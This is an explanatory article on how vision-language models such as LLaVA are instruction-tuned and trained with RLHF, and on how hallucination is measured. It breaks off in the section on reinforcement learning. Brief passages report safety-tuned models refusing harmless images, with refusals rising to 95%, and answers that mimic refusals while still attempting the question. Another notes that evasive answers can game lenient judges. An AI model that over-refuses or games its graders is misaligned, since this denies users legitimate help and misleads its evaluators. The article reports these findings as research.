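# Instruction tuning and RLHF for aligning vision-language models: what they fix and where they fall short

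## How vision-language models are built, and what aligning them means

A vision-language model (VLM), often called a "large multimodal model" or "multimodal LLM", is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. A user can ask it what a road sign in a photo means, or ask it to describe a holiday photo for someone who cannot see it. Developers usually build a VLM from existing parts, then train it further to give answers people want. The usual methods are instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people, or a model of their judgements, prefer. Both have made VLMs much more usable, though the models still sometimes describe things that are not in the picture.

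### From a photo and a question to an answer

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, built a test set to catch models inventing things. One item pairs a photo of a cut slice of toast with nothing on it with the question "Is the jam on the bread made of strawberry?" They put this question to LLaVA, an early open VLM. LLaVA has the three parts that Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models*, treat as typical: a vision encoder, a connector (here a projector) and a language model.

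The vision encoder turns the photo into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers. LLaVA uses the encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. In the version of LLaVA that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, the encoder divides the toast photo into a 24-by-24 grid of squares, each 14 by 14 pixels, and produces a vector for each of the 576 squares. The encoder also passes information between squares, so each vector reflects the area around its square as well.

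A language model cannot use these vectors directly. It works on vectors of a different length, which represent tokens (words or pieces of words). The projector converts the image vectors into that format. In LLaVA, the projector is a single linear layer, which multiplies each image vector by a learned matrix. The converted vectors then enter the language model together with the tokens of the question about jam.

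From there the process is the same as in a text chatbot. At each step the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the loop repeats with that token added to the input. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

P(answer | image, question) = P(token 1 | image, question) × P(token 2 | image, question, token 1) × …

This formula doesn't set how much the image must influence the answer. LLaVA's answer was "Yes, the jam on the bread is made of strawberry." We can't determine from one answer why the model gave it, but a plausible cause is that the question presupposes jam, and text about jam often mentions strawberries. Language bias is the tendency to answer based on what is likely in text rather than what the image shows.

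Most of a typical VLM's parameters are also in the language model. Yin and colleagues count 7.7 billion parameters in the language model of Qwen-VL, a 2023 model from Alibaba (about 80% of the total), 1.9 billion in the encoder and about 0.08 billion in the connector. Other designs connect the parts differently. InstructBLIP, also from 2023, uses a small set of learned queries to extract a limited number of vectors from the image, while DeepMind's Flamingo inserts extra layers into the language model itself. The type of connector may not matter very much. The survey cites experiments on Apple's MM1 in which image resolution and the number of image vectors mattered far more.

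### The order of training

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the training sequence as of spring 2023. Developers start with a vision encoder and a language model that were pre-trained separately. They join the two with a connector and continue pre-training on captioned images, where the model predicts each caption token by token. Often they update only the connector during this step and freeze the encoder and language model, so that neither loses what it has already learned. The captions come largely from the web and tend to be short and noisy. One collection, LAION-5B, has 5.9 billion image-caption pairs.

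A model at this stage can caption a picture but is not very useful as an assistant. Post-training, meaning all training after pre-training, starts with instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the data now consist of requests paired with good answers.

The last stage is preference training or reinforcement learning. It usually uses preference pairs, which are two answers to the same image and question with one marked as better. Developers can train a reward model on these pairs to score answers numerically, then train the VLM to produce answers that score highly. They can also train the VLM directly on the pairs, for example with direct preference optimization (DPO). For questions with a definite solution, such as a sum in a photographed exercise, a rule can check the final answer and supply the reward without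 human preferences. The 2023 account by Li and colleagues ends at instruction tuning; Sun and colleagues brought RLHF to VLMs a few months later.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

People seldom write down what they expect of a VLM, but Sun and colleagues did so in their instructions to the crowdworkers who compared answers for them. The instructions put honesty first, which means the model should give accurate information and make its uncertainty plain. If one answer contains more hallucination than the other, the worker picks the more honest one. Helpfulness decides only when both answers are free of hallucination, in which case the worker picks the one that does more to accomplish the task, provided it is not harmful. The model must first be able to follow the request, which instruction tuning is supposed to teach it. Human expectations here therefore cover following the request, staying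 true to the image, being useful, and admitting uncertainty when the image does not settle the matter.

Correctness and completeness can conflict. A model that describes every photo as "an indoor scene" will rarely be wrong, but its descriptions will seldom be useful. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which visually impaired people disagreed about whether they wanted captions to be complete or correct, so no single balance will suit everyone. Research on VLMs has mostly emphasized correctness. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) describes bringing answers closer to what the image contains as a primary objective of alignment.

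Engineers also use "aligning" to mean matching the representations of images and text. CLIP is the standard example, and *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. One encoder turns a picture into a vector and another does the same for a caption. Training on 400 million pairs pulls each picture's vector towards that of its own caption and pushes it away from the vectors of the other captions in the batch. This training doesn't use human judgments of answers, because CLIP doesn't generate answers.

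The literature uses "alignment" in both senses, sometimes within one paper. Yin and colleagues give "aligning modalities" as a purpose of pre-training and then call the final training stage "alignment tuning". Sun and colleagues attribute hallucination to misalignment between the two modalities and train on human preferences to reduce it. In their account, badly matched representations lead to answers people do not want. This may well be part of the explanation, but LLaVA still made the strawberry jam error even though its encoder came from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million matched pairs. Below, "alignment" means fitting a model's answers to human expectations.

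### Hallucination and compositionality

A hallucination is a statement in the answer about an object, attribute, number, position or action that the image does not support. The jam is a hallucinated object. Objects are the easiest to count and have received the most attention, but they may account for less than half of hallucinations. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, had annotators correct the answers of a VLM named Muffin to about 1,400 prompts. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3%, numbers for 16.5%, attributes for 10.0% and actions for 5.3%.

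Compositionality is the ability to tell how parts are combined, such as which object has which colour or who acts on whom. Another item from the test set of Sun and colleagues shows a yellow boat in front of a white yacht. LLaVA's answer had the right objects and colours but placed the boat behind the yacht. This error is a hallucination under the broad definition, but a count of invented objects would not include it. Bordes and colleagues list attributes and ordering among the things that many VLMs fail to understand, and the Winoground test isolates this weakness with pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order.

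### Counting invented objects: CHAIR, Object HalBench and AMBER

The oldest of the common measures predates VLMs in their present form. Rohrbach and colleagues devised CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) because the standard caption scores compared a caption with human-written ones and could reward an invention. In their example, a caption that sat a woman on a non-existent bench got a higher score on CIDEr, one of those metrics, than a correct caption without the bench (0.87 against 0.54). CHAIR has two versions:

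CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = sentences with a hallucinated object ÷ all sentences

Suppose a model writes "A dog sleeps on a couch next to a laptop and a cup", but there is no cup. One of the four objects it names is absent, so CHAIRi is 1/4, or 25%. CHAIRs is 100% because the only sentence names an absent object. If this caption is one of ten that name four objects each, and there are no other errors, CHAIRi falls to 1/40, or 2.5%, and CHAIRs to 1/10, or 10%.

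Rohrbach and colleagues determined what was in each picture by combining the object labels and human captions from COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photos. They counted only COCO's 80 object types, using a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as "person". The measure therefore misses any object outside those types, such as jam.

Object HalBench applies the same idea to the long descriptions that VLMs write. In the version that Yu and colleagues use, models describe 300 COCO images in response to eight differently worded prompts, and ChatGPT extracts the objects from each description in place of exact word matching. The formulas are:

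Response-level rate = responses with a hallucinated object ÷ responses that mention any COCO object

Mention-level rate = falsely mentioned COCO objects ÷ all COCO objects mentioned

The description with the missing cup again has a mention-level rate of 25%. The response-level rate differs from CHAIRs because its denominator excludes responses that name no COCO object. If one of ten responses contains an invented object and another names no COCO object, the response-level rate is 1/9, or 11.1%, while CHAIRs is 10%.

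All of these rates depend heavily on how much a model writes. Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". Its average output grew from 64 words to 91, CHAIRi rose from 10.5% to 18.8%, and CHAIRs rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. The change of wording also reversed the ranking of LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT on CHAIRi. InstructBLIP did best under both prompts, at around 2.5%, with captions of about eight words. Its low rate may partly reflect accuracy, but such short captions also leave little room for hallucinated objects.

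AMBER, a benchmark by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, therefore scores coverage as well. Annotators listed all visible objects, down to floors and carpets, in 1,004 images. For each description AMBER computes CHAIR as before, together with:

Cover = annotated objects that the answer mentions ÷ all annotated objects

If the annotators had listed a dog, a couch, a laptop, a lamp, a rug and a window, the example sentence would cover three of the six objects, or 50%. The answer "A dog" would have a perfect CHAIR of 0 but a coverage of only 17%. The other two scores are Hal, the share of answers with at least one hallucinated object, and Cog, the share of mentioned objects that come from a list of absent things the annotators thought a model was likely to hallucinate.

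The extra columns are useful because the models rank differently on each measure. MiniGPT-4 covered more objects than Qwen-VL (63.0% against 49.4%), but its CHAIR was also higher (13.6% against 5.5%). GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 with image input, had the lowest CHAIR (4.6%) and the highest coverage (67.1%) of the nine models. Yet 30.7% of its answers contained at least one invention, compared with 23.6% for Qwen-VL. Longer answers have more chances to include an error, which would explain the difference.

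AMBER also has yes/no questions about existence, attributes and relations. The relation questions cover only whether two objects touch, but they were hard for most models. LLaVA-1.5 reached 73.9% accuracy on them, where guessing on a balanced set would give 50%.

### Yes/no questions: POPE

Li and colleagues proposed a different way to avoid the problems with wording and length. In their benchmark, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), the model answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The benchmark uses 500 COCO images with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about absent ones. The absent objects are chosen at random in the random setting, by how frequent they are in the dataset in the popular setting, and by how often they appear alongside the objects in the image in the adversarial setting. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell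 from 88.7% in the random setting to 81.4% in the popular setting and 74.4% in the adversarial setting, as one would expect if models partly guess from which objects usually appear together.

The original LLaVA scored 50.8% in the adversarial setting because it answered yes to 99% of the questions. POPE's main metric, F1, partly hides this kind of failure because a model that always answers yes gets an F1 of 66.7.

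Researchers disagree about whether a model's yes/no answers reflect what it would write unprompted. Li and colleagues checked 1,303 objects whose presence InstructBLIP had denied and found none of them in its captions. This check is weaker than it looks if the captions were as short as InstructBLIP's usually are, because short captions give contradictions little chance to appear. Sun and colleagues found that yes/no results are sometimes inconsistent with a model's detailed descriptions, and Yu and colleagues rejected the yes/no format for long answers.

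*Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the benchmarks themselves. POPE's scores correlated at 0.96 with human evaluation of the same answers, which confirms that it marks answers correctly. But when the researchers reworded the questions so that the right answer flipped, the correlation between models' old and new scores was only 0.36. Qwen-VL's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 50.0%, with the model answering no almost every time. This suggests that POPE partly measures a model's tendency to say yes or no.

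The benchmark's age has added to the difficulties. *RePOPE* (2025) re-labelled the images and found errors concentrated among the questions whose official answer is yes, enough to change the F1 ranking of models. Even with corrected labels, many models exceed 90% on both the yes and the no questions. *DASH* (2025) re-examined the cases in which models had supposedly seen absent objects, judged 22.6% of those images ambiguous, and called the benchmark saturated. These problems make the figures in *SHIELD* (2025) hard to interpret. Adversarial accuracy rises only from 85.3% for Qwen2-VL to 86.2% for Qwen3-VL, two generations later. The models may have stopped improving, or the labels may not be accurate enough to show an improvement.

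Researchers still use these measures. According to the overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (May 2026), no measure of faithfulness has become standard, and researchers currently report CHAIR and POPE together with task-specific tests. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (November 2026) reports both CHAIR and POPE for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP.

### MMHal-Bench and the dispute over its judge

The toast and boat examples come from MMHal-Bench, which Sun and colleagues built to test open-ended answers. It has 96 questions, twelve in each of eight categories: attributes, absent objects, comparison, counting, spatial relations, environment, whole-image description and a miscellaneous category that includes reading text. The researchers kept only questions on which LLaVA hallucinated, so the benchmark is deliberately difficult, especially for LLaVA.

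GPT-4 grades the answers without access to the image. It receives a list of object categories in the picture, the question, a human-written answer, and the model's answer, and it returns a rating from 0 to 6. Ratings below 3 mean the answer contains a hallucination, while ratings of 3 and above mean it does not, with more points for more information. This scale does little to penalize vague answers. In one example from the grading instructions, a photo shows a sign welcoming visitors to Houston, Texas, yet an answer stating that the location cannot be determined from the image counts as free of hallucination. Sun and colleagues themselves warn that short or evasive answers can score well.

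Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases on whether an answer contained a hallucination. Within months, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on MMHal-Bench because the benchmark's text annotations are incomplete. GPT-4 sees only a list of objects in the photo and one reference answer, so if neither mentions a lamp, it cannot tell whether the photo contains one. Yu and colleagues kept GPT-4's rating for informativeness but had people assess hallucination.

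Both findings can be true. The 94% comes from answers by two models, LLaVA and IDEFICS, and GPT-4 found hallucinations in 84% of LLaVA's answers and 61% of IDEFICS's. If human raters found similar rates, a judge that marked every answer as hallucinated would have agreed with them about 70% of the time. A judge can also do well on obvious errors like the jam but misjudge the incidental details of a longer, better answer.

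*RLAIF-V* (2024), by a team that overlaps with Yu's, allows a rough check. It reports hallucination rates, as judged by GPT-4, for several models that human raters had already assessed for Yu and colleagues. GPT-4 and the human raters may have judged different answers.

| Model | Hallucination rate, human raters | Hallucination rate, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | 65.6% | 62.5% |
| RLHF-V | 52.1% | 51.0% |
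| Qwen-VL-Chat | 52.1% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4V | 31.3% | 28.1% |

With 96 questions, each answer is worth about one percentage point, so the human and GPT-4 scores differ by at most three answers for three of the four models. For Qwen-VL-Chat, they differ by thirteen. People rated it level with RLHF-V, while GPT-4 rated it far ahead. An error that large for one model is enough to reverse the conclusion of a comparison between two training methods.

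Other checks mostly support the doubts about MMHal-Bench's scores. Amirloo and colleagues disagreed with about 20% of the scores they examined, and made a version whose judge can see the image. Yan and colleagues, using the newer GPT-4o as judge, measured a correlation of 0.75 with human evaluation and considered only 79% of the sampled items valid. *RLAIF-V* also supports Yu's diagnosis of the cause. It introduces a benchmark that gives the judge a thorough written description of each image, and reports 96% agreement with people. This suggests that a judge doesn't need the image if the description is complete enough.

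Researchers still use MMHal-Bench with its original design. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (August 2026) kept the text-only prompt and used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. *SHIELD* had already switched to a later version of GPT-4 because OpenAI has deprecated the one Sun and colleagues used. Scores can therefore differ between papers just because the judge has changed.

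## LLaVA: instruction tuning on examples written by a text model

LLaVA, whose mistakes supplied the questions for MMHal-Bench, dates from April 2023. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted to build a model that could hold a conversation about a picture, but they lacked training data. The web has billions of captioned images, but hardly anyone had collected requests about images together with good answers, and having people write them would have taken a long time. Developers of text chatbots had dealt with the same shortage by having a stronger model write the examples. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) explains that no such model was publicly available for images. OpenAI had published sample answers from a GPT-4 that accepted pictures, but outsiders could use only a version that read text, so Liu and colleagues used that version to write their examples.

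### Writing about pictures from captions and boxes

For each photo, GPT-4 received text from COCO's human annotations: a few captions and a list of objects, each with four numbers defining a rectangle around it (a bounding box). For a photo of travellers loading a car in an underground garage, the input had five captions and entries such as "person: [0.681, 0.242, 0.774, 0.694]".

GPT-4 used this input to write about 158,000 examples for about 80,000 images: 58,000 conversations about the image's contents, 23,000 detailed descriptions, and 77,000 answers to questions that require reasoning, such as what challenges the travellers face. People wrote only a few examples of each type for GPT-4 to imitate.

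GPT-4 had to write the conversations as if the assistant could see the picture, and the researchers kept only questions with definite answers. So the examples are confident statements about images GPT-4 never saw, and they give the model being trained little or no practice in saying that a question can't be answered from the picture. In the garage example, GPT-4 put one person on the left, one in the middle and one on the right, which it could work out from the boxes. It added that all three were packing together for a trip. The captions make that likely, but they don't specify how many of the people were packing.

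### Two stages, one loss

In the first training stage, the team took 595,000 captioned web images, paired each with a request for a brief description, and used the caption as the answer. They froze the vision encoder and the language model (Vicuna, an open chatbot) and updated only the projector. In the second stage, they kept the encoder frozen and trained the projector and language model together on three passes through the 158,000 GPT-4 examples. The first stage seems to have been worthwhile, since skipping it cut accuracy from 90.9% to 85.8% in a version trained for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions.

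Both stages use the ordinary next-token loss of a language model, restricted to the answer:

loss = − Σ log P(answer token i | image, request, earlier tokens)

The sum runs over the tokens of the answer, including the marker that ends it. The tokens of the request are only input and add nothing to the loss. With base-2 logarithms, if the model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, the loss is 1 + 2 = 3 bits. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the written answers more probable. The loss doesn't measure whether an answer matches the picture, so a token that names an absent cup counts as much as one that names a real dog.

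### What LLaVA gained

To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues built LLaVA-Bench. For its first version, they generated 90 questions about 30 COCO images, using the same method as for the training data. GPT-4 writes a reference answer to each question from the image's text annotations, then grades both that answer and LLaVA's, again without seeing the image. LLaVA's score is its grade as a percentage of the reference answer's grade.

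| Instruction data | Conversation | Description | Reasoning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 24.0 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Conversations only | 76.5 | 59.8 | 84.9 | 73.8 |
| Conversations, 5% of descriptions, 10% of reasoning | 81.0 | 68.4 | 91.5 | 80.5 |
| Descriptions and reasoning only | 81.5 | 73.3 | 90.8 | 81.9 |
| All | 83.1 | 75.3 | 96.5 | 85.1 |

Most of the gain comes from having any instruction data at all. A model trained without conversations scored higher on conversation questions (81.5) than one trained only on conversations (76.5), so much of what the model learns seems to be a general habit of responding to the request. LLaVA's scores are somewhat inflated, though, because GPT-4 wrote the training and reference answers and also graded the responses. This gives an advantage to a model that has learned to write like GPT-4, whether or not it interprets images well.

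A second version of the benchmark has 60 questions on 24 more varied images, including memes and paintings, with detailed descriptions written by people. LLaVA scored 67.3 on it, against 38.1 for BLIP-2, an earlier VLM without this kind of tuning. Nearly all of the difference comes from descriptions and reasoning. The two models scored similarly on conversation questions (57.3 against 54.6), but LLaVA led 81.7 to 32.9 on reasoning. BLIP-2 apparently extracted enough from the images to answer simple questions but couldn't use its language model's knowledge.

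One example in the paper is a photo of a man ironing clothes on the back of a taxi. When asked what is unusual about it, BLIP-2 replied "a man is sitting on the back of a yellow cab", while LLaVA explained that people normally iron at home and that doing it on a vehicle is unsafe. When next asked what was happening in the scene, LLaVA described the man as holding a portable ladder. GPT-4's answer about the same photo, published by OpenAI, mentioned an ironing board and no ladder.

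Another failure resembles the strawberry jam on the empty toast. When shown a refrigerator that held yogurt and, separately, strawberries, LLaVA said yes when asked whether there was strawberry-flavoured yogurt. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes perceives an image as a "bag of patches", registering the parts but not how they belong together. Language bias would lead to the same answer, since "strawberry yogurt" is a common phrase, so we can't tell from this example which explanation is right.

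### How the examples plant errors

The simplest problem is false content. Yu and colleagues argue that answers written from text annotations inevitably bring hallucinations into the training data. They fine-tuned their base model, Muffin, on VQAv2, a dataset of questions about images with answers written by people. The share of answers in which human raters found a hallucination fell from 74.7% to 65.1%. Much of the change came from number errors, which fell from 26.0% of answers to 17.1%, while object errors (33.6% to 34.3%) and position errors (16.4% to 17.1%) didn't improve. If training on VQAv2's short answers also made Muffin's answers shorter, that alone would have lowered its hallucination rate.

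Removing bad examples helped much less. Sun and colleagues scored LLaVA's data with a reward model and discarded 30%, 50% or 70% of it before training. The LLaVA-Bench score rose from 81.0 to between 81.2 and 81.8, and results on POPE and MMHal-Bench hardly changed. Perhaps the reward model was too weak to pick out the false answers. But Sun and colleagues also describe a problem that filtering for accuracy would not solve.

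Suppose a kitchen photo contains a cup too small for LLaVA's encoder to register. COCO's annotators marked the cup, so GPT-4 correctly mentions it in the training example. LLaVA can lower its loss on this example only by making "cup" more probable for any kitchen photo. Whoever writes the answers doesn't know what the model can perceive, so imitating those answers teaches the model to guess. Something similar happens in text models. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025) cites several studies in which training on facts new to a model made it overconfident. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), adds that the usual instruction data implicitly teach a model to answer every question, even those it can't answer.

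Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, put a number on how little the loss rewards looking at the picture. They compare the best possible model with the best possible model that ignores the image. The difference in their average loss is

H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. Take yes/no questions that the image always settles. If half the answers are yes, the model that ignores the image can only guess, and its loss is 1 bit per question higher. If 90% are yes, it can always put 90% on yes, and the penalty shrinks to 0.47 bits. If all the answers are yes, the penalty is zero, and a model that says yes to everything is optimal. The original LLaVA came close to this on POPE.

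The result shows that more data of the same kind won't necessarily help, but it describes ideal models and doesn't show that any particular VLM ignores its input. Ahmed and colleagues studied ten kinds of images, from chest X-rays to video frames, and found that for 46% of the questions, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. Standard training data also never pair a question with a blank or mismatched image, so the loss doesn't constrain what the model does in those cases.

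### Short answers and long answers

A natural remedy is to add examples written by people who saw the pictures. Before using RLHF, Sun and colleagues did this by converting three existing collections into instruction data: 83,000 yes/no questions from VQAv2, 16,000 multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA, and 23,000 captions from Flickr30k. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA with each collection alone and with all three. The table includes MMBench, a multiple-choice test of general visual ability.

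| Added to LLaVA's data | POPE (F1) | MMBench | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.0 | 38.7 | 81.0 | 1.3 |
| VQAv2 (yes/no) | 82.0 | 42.9 | 30.4 | 2.0 |
| A-OKVQA (multiple choice) | 79.8 | 48.5 | 34.7 | 1.1 |
| Flickr30k (captions) | 77.6 | 37.8 | 46.6 | 1.5 |
| All three | 82.7 | 52.1 | 86.3 | 1.8 |

Yes/no training improved results most on POPE's yes/no questions, and multiple-choice training improved them most on MMBench. Sun and colleagues think this may be because the training and test formats match. A format mismatch probably explains the collapse on LLaVA-Bench, since a model used to answering "yes" or "B" will do badly when graded on helpfulness and detail, even if it perceives images as well as before. The VQAv2 model looks clearly improved on POPE alone. It also has the highest MMHal-Bench score in the table, but that benchmark is lenient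 towards short answers.

The amount of short-answer data doesn't explain the pattern. If the single-collection runs started from the same 98,000 LLaVA examples as the full mixture, A-OKVQA made up only about a seventh of the data in its run, yet the LLaVA-Bench score still fell by 46 points. LLaVA's own examples are a minority in the full mixture, which gets the best score. Variety may matter more, because a model trained on one extra format can use it everywhere, whereas a model trained on several has to work out from the request which one to use. This is a guess, since none of the runs tests it directly.

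LLaVA-1.5, the next version, added question-answering data from academic datasets and used a larger connector. In the human evaluation by Yu and colleagues, 61.0% of its answers contained a hallucination, compared with 80.8% for the original LLaVA. This improvement can't be attributed to the data alone because the model changed in other ways too.

### LRV-Instruction: questions about things that are absent

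*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023), by a separate team of Liu, Lin and colleagues, addresses the tendency of VLMs to say yes. The team noticed that most VLMs had been trained only on "positive" instructions, which ask about things that are in the image. Their dataset, LRV-Instruction, has 400,000 examples, many of them "negative" instructions with a false premise that the target answer corrects. Some mention an object or activity that isn't in the image. Others give a real object the wrong attribute, such as blue trousers on a woman wearing something else, or get a name, date or event wrong.

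Text-only GPT-4 again wrote the examples, but with more information about each image. The images came mostly from Visual Genome, which typically has captions for 21 regions of each image. The team also told GPT-4 to keep answers under 30 words, to limit invented detail. Ten annotators checked 500 examples and accepted 85% of the answers. If that rate holds for the whole set, around 60,000 of its answers are faulty.

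The team fine-tuned two VLMs, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl. On MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions, mPLUG-Owl's accuracy rose from 55% to 78% when the correct answer was no, and from 62% to 69% when it was yes. Its accuracy on POPE rose from 52% to 86% in the random setting but only from 60% to 65% in the adversarial one. The model had learned to answer no, but it still had trouble telling when no was correct. False attributes also remained harder than absent objects. GPT-4 rated the tuned model's accuracy 6.5 out of 10 on false attributes and 8.9 on absent objects.

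Accuracy depended heavily on the mix of positive and negative instructions in training. Training on only positive instructions gave below 10% accuracy on the negative test questions, and training on only negative ones gave 10% on the positive questions. An even split gave 92% on the positive questions and over 80% on the negative ones, which is roughly what the formula of Ahmed and colleagues predicts.

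An LRV-trained model did much worse in a later human evaluation by Yu and colleagues, which found hallucinations in 82.9% of its answers, slightly more than in the original LLaVA's. It also scored far below LLaVA for helpfulness on LLaVA-Bench (61.7 against 85.4 for conversation, 55.0 against 96.3 for reasoning). It did better on Object HalBench, where 32.3% of its descriptions included an invented object, about half of LLaVA's 63.0%. But the share of object mentions that were false was only modestly lower, at 22.3% against 29.5%. Fewer mentions per description would produce this pattern, and Yu and colleagues attribute the method's effect to shorter answers. The comparison isn't controlled, because the LRV models start from a different base than LLaVA. Still, it suggests that negative instructions taught the model to reject false premises in questions without making its own descriptions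 much more accurate.

### What newer instruction sets do differently

Text-only models were soon replaced by ones that could see the images. By November 2023 GPT-4V was available, and *To See is to Believe* (2023) used it to write instruction data directly from images. This approach depended on OpenAI's model. *Molmo and PixMo* (2024) argues that open VLMs trained on such data are effectively distilled copies of proprietary ones, and it builds its own datasets without using another VLM at any step.

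Instruction-tuning sets from 2025 are more than a hundred times the size of LLaVA's. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), from the same line of models, uses 22 million examples. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) merged over 200 public sources into 24 million examples, and people audited samples of each conversion. They also had a VLM rate every exchange on criteria that included how far the answer depends on the image. In their experiments, keeping all the exchanges worked better than dropping the low-rated ones. But they used a small, 460-million-parameter model and no dedicated hallucination test, so whether dropping those exchanges would improve grounding is still an open question.

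In *Bee*, Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2025) filtered more heavily. They started with 24 million examples and used Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which takes the image as input, to discard requests that didn't fit the image, such as "solve the function problem" beside a photo of oranges. The same model then rewrote many short answers as step-by-step explanations. The team compared each explanation's conclusion with the original answer, sent examples that failed to a stronger model for another attempt, and discarded those that failed again. In their ablation, cleaning improved benchmark results, and adding the explanations improved them further.

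A drawback of this filter is that it removes questions the picture can't answer, which are the ones that could teach a model to admit when it can't tell. Of the 15 million examples that remain, about 43,000 come from LRV-Instruction and 17,000 from a set named "IDK", or 0.4% in total.

By contrast, the post-training data for Google's open Gemma models include examples that encourage hedging and refusals. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), these examples improved factuality scores without lowering others. However, the habit can be superficial. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) trained three VLMs to decline questions that the image can't answer. The models refused more often, but some responses used the language of refusal and still attempted an answer.

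To address the gap they had found in standard data, Ahmed and colleagues showed each training question four times, with its proper image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind, and trained the model to decline in the last three cases. Because the question stays the same, the model can't tell from the wording whether to decline, as it might with a false premise. After a preliminary stage that trained only the connector, followed by this training, ten VLMs answered 3–18% of questions with invalid images as if the image were valid, down from 45–88%. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the same kind. The training also made the models more likely to decline when the image was fine, at rates that varied between 3.5% and 25% across four training runs of a single model.

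Image training can also weaken refusals that a language model learned in text. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) found that turning Llama 2 Chat into a VLM weakened its refusals of harmful requests even when the training data were safe, and that safety training in text alone didn't protect it once images were involved. The usual remedy is to add safety examples that include images to the instruction data. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) used a dataset called VLGuard for this and reported far less harmful output with similar or better helpfulness. But in the later *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025), models tuned on VLGuard often rejected harmless images with an "I'm sorry". *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which the same data raised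 a Qwen3-VL model's refusals of harmless requests from 21% to 95%.

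## LLaVA-RLHF: a reward model trained on human judgements of hallucination

Instruction tuning trains a model on answers it didn't write. If the model has learned to guess that kitchens contain cups, nothing in the training marks its own wrong guesses as wrong. Reinforcement learning can, because it scores answers the model writes itself. In September 2023, Sun and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to LLaVA, with scores based on human judgements of hallucination. They describe the resulting model, LLaVA-RLHF, as the first VLM trained with RLHF.

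### Ten thousand comparisons for $3,000

The team began with the LLaVA models they had already tuned on a mixture of examples written by GPT-4 and by humans. They had held back 60,000 of LLaVA's conversations. For 10,000 of these, the tuned model wrote new versions of the last answer, sampled with enough randomness that they differed. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then compared two versions at a time. The comparisons cost about $3,000 in total, or 30 cents each.

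To put honesty before helpfulness, workers compared two responses on helpfulness only when they had judged them tied on hallucinations. But a single reward model was trained on all the labels, so its score combined accuracy and helpfulness. Sun and colleagues considered a separate reward model for honesty but left it for future work.

These are difficult judgements for 30 cents. In one of the worked examples for the crowdworkers, one description of a busy street mentions vehicles that aren't there and the other mentions an umbrella that nobody is holding, and the worker has to decide which is worse. Another example shows a cat on a couch. According to the explanation, the first answer gets the position of the paws wrong and the second is factual, yet the label above it marks the first as having fewer hallucinations. This may just be a slip in the paper, but if the crowdworkers saw the example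 in that form, it taught them the opposite of the rule.

### The reward model

The reward model is another copy of the tuned LLaVA with a small change at the end. Where LLaVA would predict the next token, an extra layer turns the output at the last token of the answer into a single number, the reward r. For each preference pair the loss is

loss = − log σ(r(better answer) − r(worse answer)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

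The function σ turns the difference between the rewards into a probability that the better answer is preferred. Suppose the model gives the better answer a reward of 1.2 and the worse one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the probability is σ(0.8) = 0.69 and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37 (with natural logarithms). If the rewards were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training to reduce the loss therefore raises the better answer's reward relative to the worse one's.

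The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 5.2 and 4.4 give the same loss, so a reward of 1.2 doesn't by itself mean that an answer is accurate. The label also doesn't identify which phrase was wrong, so the reward model can lower its loss by learning to recognize hallucinations or anything else that tends to go with the preferred answers, such as length or a confident tone.

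### Proximal policy optimization with a KL penalty

The reinforcement learning used 72,000 questions: 50,000 from the remaining LLaVA conversations, 12,000 multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA and 10,000 yes/no questions from VQAv2. The team took only the first question from each conversation, because later ones would have put GPT-4's earlier answers, including any hallucinations, into the model's input.

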